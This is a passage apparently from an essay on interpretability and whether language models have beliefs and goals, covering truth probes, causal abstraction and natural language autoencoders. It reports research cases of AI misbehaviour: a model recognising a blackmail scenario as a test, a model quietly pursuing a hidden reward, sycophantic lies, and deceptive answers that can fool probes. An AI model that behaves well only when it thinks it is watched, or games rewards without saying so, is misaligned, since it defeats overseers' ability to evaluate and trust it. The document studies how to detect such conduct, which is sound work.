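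The check can reject a correct answer, as it does with $P$, which is plainly one of the threshold network's variables. The network's output depends only on the sum of its hidden units, so any difference between them has no effect on the final step. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), copying $P$ raises the sum to 1.88 and correctly changes the answer to "true". If we copy only the part of $P$'s direction that affects the sum, the sum is 1.28 and the answer stays "false".

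Another easy way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether the edited activations also occur on ordinary inputs. After the correct swap, the threshold network's hidden units are 0.60 and 1.28, the same values as for the ordinary input (1, 1). In the bridge example, the pair (0.5, 0.5) occurs only when someone intervenes. This check won't be conclusive in every case, but it would have exposed this illusion.

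### What should limit the search?

The easiest restriction to apply is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable when there is independent reason to think that the features are linear. Linear maps can still find variables that occupy several dimensions. For instance, a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle of weekdays. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that required a nonlinear map. This is weak evidence that linear maps are enough, because researchers often search only with linear tools. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols are an exception, since they stored each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length.

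Requiring the map to be linear doesn't rule out false matches either. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that rotations could score above chance on networks with random weights if the hidden layer was far larger than the input. In the experiments with Pythia, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's ability during training, but it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

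We could instead allow any map and prefer simpler ones. Researchers had the same argument about probes and proposed several measures of complexity, but never agreed on how much accuracy to give up for a simpler probe. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the simplicity of the program matters too. Suppose an equality network treats one pair of different objects as the same. The network has misrepresented that pair if our program tests for equality, but if we write the exception into the program, the match is perfect and there is no error. The same problem arises for the frog whose state might represent *fly* or *fly or bee*. To say that the network made a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler program even though it fits less well.

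Success on new inputs is a better guide, provided that the inputs are new in the right way. The flexible maps worked on unseen sentences when the names were familiar, but when Sutter and colleagues tested one on names absent from its training data, it failed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability should explain how a network generalises, so an explanation that fails on new names doesn't explain what it should. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar limit for experiments on refusal. If changing some activations makes a model refuse more often, we have learned something about its behaviour on the prompts tested, but we can't conclude that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

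The most demanding test is to predict behaviour that wasn't used in the search. Suppose we find a region for singular and plural subjects using only the choice between "is" and "are". If the model uses that region to represent number, changing it should also affect whether the model later writes "himself" or "themselves". We wouldn't expect a map that had only learned to produce the right verb to get the pronoun right too. This test doesn't require us to decide beforehand what shape the region should have. But if it fails, the reason could be only that the model represents number separately for verbs and pronouns.

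### Is a causal mediator a representation?

Pressing a doorbell sends a current to the bell. The current carries information about whether someone is pressing the button, and whether the bell rings depends on the current. A short circuit can make the bell ring when nobody is there. If we could swap the currents between a house with a visitor and a house without one, the bells would respond just as a simple program predicts. But adding that the current *represents* a visitor explains nothing more about the doorbell.

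John Krakauer and William Ramsey raised an objection of this kind in 2026 against claims about representations in the brain. Ramsey was one of the philosophers who argued in 1990 that certain networks would have no beliefs. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise the objection, neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much if they called the states they call representations causal mediators, the steps through which a cause produces its effect. Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence before anyone calls a state a representation, such as evidence about how higher-level operations use it.

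Some philosophers think this asks for too much too early. Ramsey argued in 2007 that mere causal detectors shouldn't count as representations. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, answer that scientists have good reason to use "representation" broadly, since nobody yet knows which properties will matter in explaining cognition. Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, defends behaviour as a different source of evidence. Scientists often infer unobserved states from the behaviour those states would explain, and he thinks they can infer representations in the same way.

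The equality network partly meets the stricter standard. Its state for *the first two objects match* leads to "yes" if the second pair also matches and to "no" if it doesn't, whereas the doorbell's current always has the same effect. A later step compares the results for the two pairs, much as Mallory's heating system compares two thermometers. Discussing motor commands, Zina Ward makes the related proposal that a state counts as a representation only if it isn't tied to one specific behaviour. A determined sceptic could still describe the equality network as a set of switches.

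A swap also shows what a state does now, but not whether training selected it for the information it carries, which Coelho Mollo and Millière require. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* leaves open whether training is the right kind of selection, so theories that require such selection may need changes before they apply to AI.

Someone who only wants to change a network's behaviour can ignore this dispute, because they only need to find a causal mediator. The dispute matters more when we want to understand the network's mistakes. If BERT rejects the sentence about John because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, we can expect it to get other sentences wrong when they use the word as a noun. We could call the same internal state a mediator and list its effects one by one, but we would need to know what the state stands for to see what those sentences have in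 common.

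## Can a model's beliefs and goals be read without sentence-like parts?

Researchers may know what an internal state stands for without knowing what role it has. In a chess program, a state that represents winning could be a prediction or an aim. Chalmers wants a tool that would tell the two apart, and calls the task thought logging. The tool would start from the facts about a network's computation and surroundings, and produce a running record of its attitudes. For the program that moves its queen to f8, Chalmers suggests a record along these lines:

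| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement, with probability 0.8 | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

The log is made of sentences, but the program need not be.

Safety researchers have a practical reason to want such a log, since a model may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to retire it and that he is having an affair. Claude didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a tool that turns activations into text produced the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that phrase reflects how Claude saw the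 situation, Claude's restraint is weak evidence of what it would do outside a test. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes, so it can't replace the log.

### Four conditions for a belief

Most of the work so far concerns judgements rather than goals. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as representing a belief. The state should be accurate, meaning mostly right on subjects the model should know about. It should also be coherent, so if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. The third condition, uniformity, is that the same way of reading the state should work across subjects, such as geography and medicine. The fourth, use, is that the model should draw on the state when it produces its output.

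These conditions go beyond Harding's tests, which a state that represents one fact in isolation could pass. They still don't require a particular format, so a state could meet all four even if no part of it stood for Paris or for France.

A model's judgements should also be coherent with what it has just read. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a test that puts a premise, sometimes affirmed and sometimes negated, before the statement of interest. If the statement is "Ana is in Europe", a probe that reads the model's judgements should respond differently after "Ana is in Rome" than after "Ana is not in Rome". The paper argues that a probe whose outputs aren't coherent has failed to reveal a judgement or belief.

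### Probes that failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small network to sort true statements from false ones using a language model's activations at the last token. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels and instead looked for a direction in the activations that separates a statement from its negation, classifying one as true and the other as false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes trained on ordinary statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Millière and Buckner explain that such a probe may have learned to detect something like a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

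Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported directions that transferred better, including to negated statements. One of their methods subtracts the average activation vector for false statements from the average for true ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked their results with a classifier that used only the wording of the statements. When trained on affirmed and negated statements about cities and tested on negated claims about Spanish words, this classifier had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes had reached 0.96 in Llama-2-13B and 0.99 in Llama-2-70B.

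Probes also transferred badly from statements that one number is larger than another to statements that one is smaller, scoring 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the larger one. A probe that detected only whether the first number is bigger would get every "larger than" statement right and every "smaller than" statement wrong. The score of 0.07 suggests that the smaller model's probe had learned something close to this.

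### Two directions for truth

Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is universal*, explain the trouble with negation by proposing that a model represents truth along two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation vector is then approximately

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P ,$$

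where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose effect depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement contains "not".

Suppose $\mu$ is zero, $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2). If we use only affirmative statements, subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones gives a probe along (1, 2). If we include negated statements, the second coordinates cancel and the probe lies along (1, 0).

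| Statement | Activation vector | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Berlin is the capital of France | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe gets both negated statements backwards, and the second gets all four statements right. The second number in each vector is positive whenever the statement would be true without any "not". A natural interpretation is that the model represents whether Berlin is the capital as well as whether the whole sentence is true.

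The balance between the two seems to change from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified similar statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes were almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers. A researcher who picked a layer by its score on affirmative statements could easily have picked one where the probe failed on negated statements.

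### Is there one truth direction?

Uniformity has been the hardest condition to meet. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among tests of factual recall but often failed to transfer between other kinds of task, where the truth directions were nearly perpendicular. The paper presents this as evidence against a universal truth direction.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the angles alone. If $t_P$ in the example were (0, 1), a probe trained only on affirmative statements would lie along (1, 1) and one trained only on negated statements along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, yet (1, 0) sorts all four statements correctly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which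 a model tells to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. The model therefore seems to have some directions that work broadly and others that work only in one domain. Probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods in versions of models without chat training, so chat training may cause models to represent the two more differently.

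*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed the form of statements while keeping their meaning, and tested three methods of separating true statements from false ones on four families of models. Separation got worse as the statements looked less like the models' training text. This counts against treating the states these methods detect as stable beliefs, because a person's belief that Paris is in France doesn't normally depend on how someone phrases the question.

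A probe may also track something that usually accompanies truth. This may have happened with the probe that reversed during a conversation. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it has been told to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest answers could have learned either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares this to the problem with negation. If the model later follows an instruction to deceive, the probe may reverse even though the model still represents the truth. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive cases.

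Role-play is harder to interpret. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models took on the views of people from earlier eras. One probe distinguished falsehoods that people of the time believed from falsehoods they didn't. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of the truth probe, so a model may represent what its character would endorse separately from what is true. The paper cautions that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes.

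A truth direction plausibly develops because it helps a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studied a one-layer model trained on pairs of statements, in which the second is reliable when the first is true and random otherwise. Such a model predicts better if it becomes less confident after reading a falsehood, and it developed a truth direction that adjusted its confidence in this way. This role in prediction comes close to satisfying the use condition, but it also means the direction might represent *this text is reliable* rather than *this statement is true*.

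In most of these experiments, a researcher supplies a statement and the probe reads only whether the model treats it as true. Researchers can therefore read something belief-like without finding sentence-like parts. This method is not enough to produce a thought log, because nobody knows in advance which statements to test. The propositional probes that use binding labels can produce whole propositions, but only of a few fixed types.

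### Training a model to describe activations

A newer approach trains a second language model to put the activations into words. In LatentQA, the second model learns to answer questions about an activation vector, using cases where researchers know the answer from the text that produced it. For instance, if the first model had a hidden instruction to act as a pirate, the right answer to a question about its persona is "a pirate". *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks, including recovering the surrounding text. The resulting models could answer unfamiliar kinds of question, and matched or exceeded the best existing methods on tests in which an investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model.

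Training of this sort needs known answers, which are missing for the most interesting questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with natural language autoencoders, or NLAs. An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its middle layer is a passage of English. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description $z$ of an activation vector $h$. Another, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average of

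$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study. They first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. After this step, the reconstruction accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60% to 80%.

The NLA's descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, even before anything in the prompt suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed from this that some of the training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such data.

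### Detecting invented details

Like the propositional probes, an NLA produces statements whatever format the model uses internally, so its output is not evidence about that format. It is also unclear how much of the content to believe, because training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separately measured whether descriptions help identify a text and whether their claims are true. Given descriptions from four publicly released NLAs, another language model picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But when a model that could also see the source text checked each claim in the descriptions, it found more than 75% unsupported or contradicted. For a text about a performer named Di'Jonn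 Grizzell, one description gave three different real names, all wrong.

A description that correctly reports what a model plans to write next would count as unsupported in these figures, because the plan isn't in the text. But invented names are plainly errors, and when Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee accurate descriptions. In one experiment, Claude wrote false descriptions for the practice stage, and training then proceeded as usual. In the resulting NLA, 99.3% of claims were implausible, yet its reconstruction accounted for 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA that started from normal descriptions. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions correctly quoted the last word of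 the text, which matters most for reconstruction. Training did remove padding. When every practice description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared early in training. The test used one small model.

There are several ways to catch an invented detail, and they differ in what they can check:

- **Claims about the text** can be compared with the text. In Claude Opus 4.6, claims about general themes held up more often than claims about names or details.
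- **Repetition** helps, because true claims tended to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.
- **Deleting a claim** and measuring the damage to the reconstruction gives only a weak signal. True claims mattered more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim.
- **Paraphrasing or translating** the description tests for a private code between the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this did little harm to the reconstruction, so there was little sign of one.

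None of these can confirm a claim about what the model believes, since the text doesn't contain the answer. To test such a claim, researchers have to change the situation or the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of test awareness in the descriptions were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the team made the evaluations more realistic. This shows that the descriptions track something related to being tested, but it doesn't settle whether Claude judged *I am being tested* or only represented the text as looking like a test. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has the same ambiguity.

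Changing the training may reduce the number of invented claims. Lek and colleagues point out that reconstruction can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Learning that it is horizontal rules out two of the four. But the best guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2 with or without that information, so the training does not reward it. Their alternative also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector, and ruling out two possibilities then does help. Across three models, this method kept substantial gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct the source text from the activation and have a separate model answer questions about the reconstructed text, which anyone can inspect before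 trusting an answer.

### Reading goals

Goals are harder to read than beliefs. To train a truth probe, researchers need statements whose truth they know. To train a goal probe, they would need examples labelled with the model's goals, which are what they are trying to find out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that we can safely assume an animal wants food and safety, but can't make a similar assumption about a language model. And if a model that only converses asserts one thing and then the opposite, researchers have no other actions from which to tell which it believes.

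Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a known fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools.

Another way is to use the principle that connects beliefs, goals and actions. In one of the team's experiments, a user asked Claude for an odd number, while the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description at the formula, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activations. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than after a random change. If altering what a system takes to be rewarded alters its choice,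 we have some evidence that it is pursuing the reward, even though nobody has found a state that represents the goal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the edit might have made even numbers less attractive directly.

Another question is what should count as a plan. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, its activations at the end of the first line already contain information about the last word of the second. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description changed the rhyme about half the time. Williams argues that these states differ from human intentions because alternative rhymes keep influencing the line after the model has selected one. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan open while they carry out their main one.

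### Do attitudes need matching parts?

Goldstein and Levinstein draw on theories of representation in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) to argue that language models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. This supports attributing at least the representational side of belief to the models. But they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and that the evidence on those is inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can follow complex plans, but a sceptic can answer that their replies often change with the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to say what they are disposed to do.

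Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them, as Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They therefore don't need any of this internal evidence. They take beliefs to be patterns in what the system does, so nothing inside it has to correspond to each belief, and Network A could have beliefs despite its tangled weights. The usual objection is Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Its behaviour might be well explained by beliefs, but most people deny that it has any. An interpretationist can accept the odd result that the machine has beliefs, or add a requirement about how the behaviour is produced, which would make internal evidence relevant again.

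Another objection is that behaviour may fit too many explanations, as with the chess program that might want to win or to lose. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that incompatible sets of attitudes can satisfy every constraint equally well, in which case there is no single correct thought log to recover. Suppose an AI agent will pay up to £2 to insure a parcel. It might give the parcel a 20% chance of getting lost and value it at £10, or give it an 80% chance and value it at £2.50. The expected loss is £2 either way, so both logs predict the same purchases.

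Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, replies that we need a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. If the agent has read that the carrier loses one parcel in five, the first log is better. No real system is fully rational, as Wilder admits, but without some such standard any behaviour fits some bizarre set of beliefs. Internal evidence could also help, as it did with the chess program, and so could more behaviour, since the two logs imply different amounts that the agent would pay to replace the parcel.

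Some uncertainty would remain. If you believe you left your keys at home, there may be no fact about whether you also believe you left them on the bed. That seems tolerable in a log of a model's beliefs and goals, as long as the logs that fit equally well contain the same answers to the questions that matter for safety.

The parcel example also shows why attributing attitudes one at a time is risky. We can't settle on a probability of 20% without settling on a value of £10. Shea argues more generally, in *Representation and Agency*, that those who believe in real internal representations usually look for each one separately, so nothing in their approach ensures that the representations fit together. An agent needs mechanisms that balance its goals in a fairly stable way, or it will keep undoing its own work. Someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends has to weigh the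 two consistently. As Sprevak and Fallon put it, perhaps we should ascribe representations to agents "en bloc".

People are often incoherent, though, and some philosophers think a person's beliefs come in fragments that different situations bring out. Shea allows for this by treating coherence as a matter of degree. He also requires coherence only of agents. A model with badly conflicting goals might not be an agent and still have states that represent bridges or parcels, which researchers could still find one at a time.

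### Behaviour across contexts

Friedman and Duede think researchers should start by observing behaviour in many realistic settings. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A traveller might think the bridge is probably open but plan her route as if it were closed, because she must not miss her flight. On an ordinary day she would drive to the bridge. Belief depends on the evidence, so hers is the same on both days, but what she accepts changes with what is at stake. A truth probe tested in one setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because both would affect the output and both could be fairly coherent.

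Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on electric fish, which sense objects through the electric fields they produce. Researchers first studied the fishes' responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals mostly resemble communication, whereas prey produces narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools, and how much of the conversation the model can see.

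The best reply is that a model may behave differently when it takes itself to be observed. Adding more tests doesn't help if the model treats all of them as tests, and in the blackmail scenario neither Claude's conduct nor its written reasoning gave any sign that it was doing so. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave strategically when they detect observation, and they don't want to abandon internal methods. Behavioural and internal evidence can also be combined in one experiment. Researchers could make a mistake about the bridge more harmful, keep the evidence about the bridge the same, and watch both the model's advice and the truth probe. If the advice changed but the probe's reading didn't, that would suggest the model was accepting that the bridge is closed without believing it.
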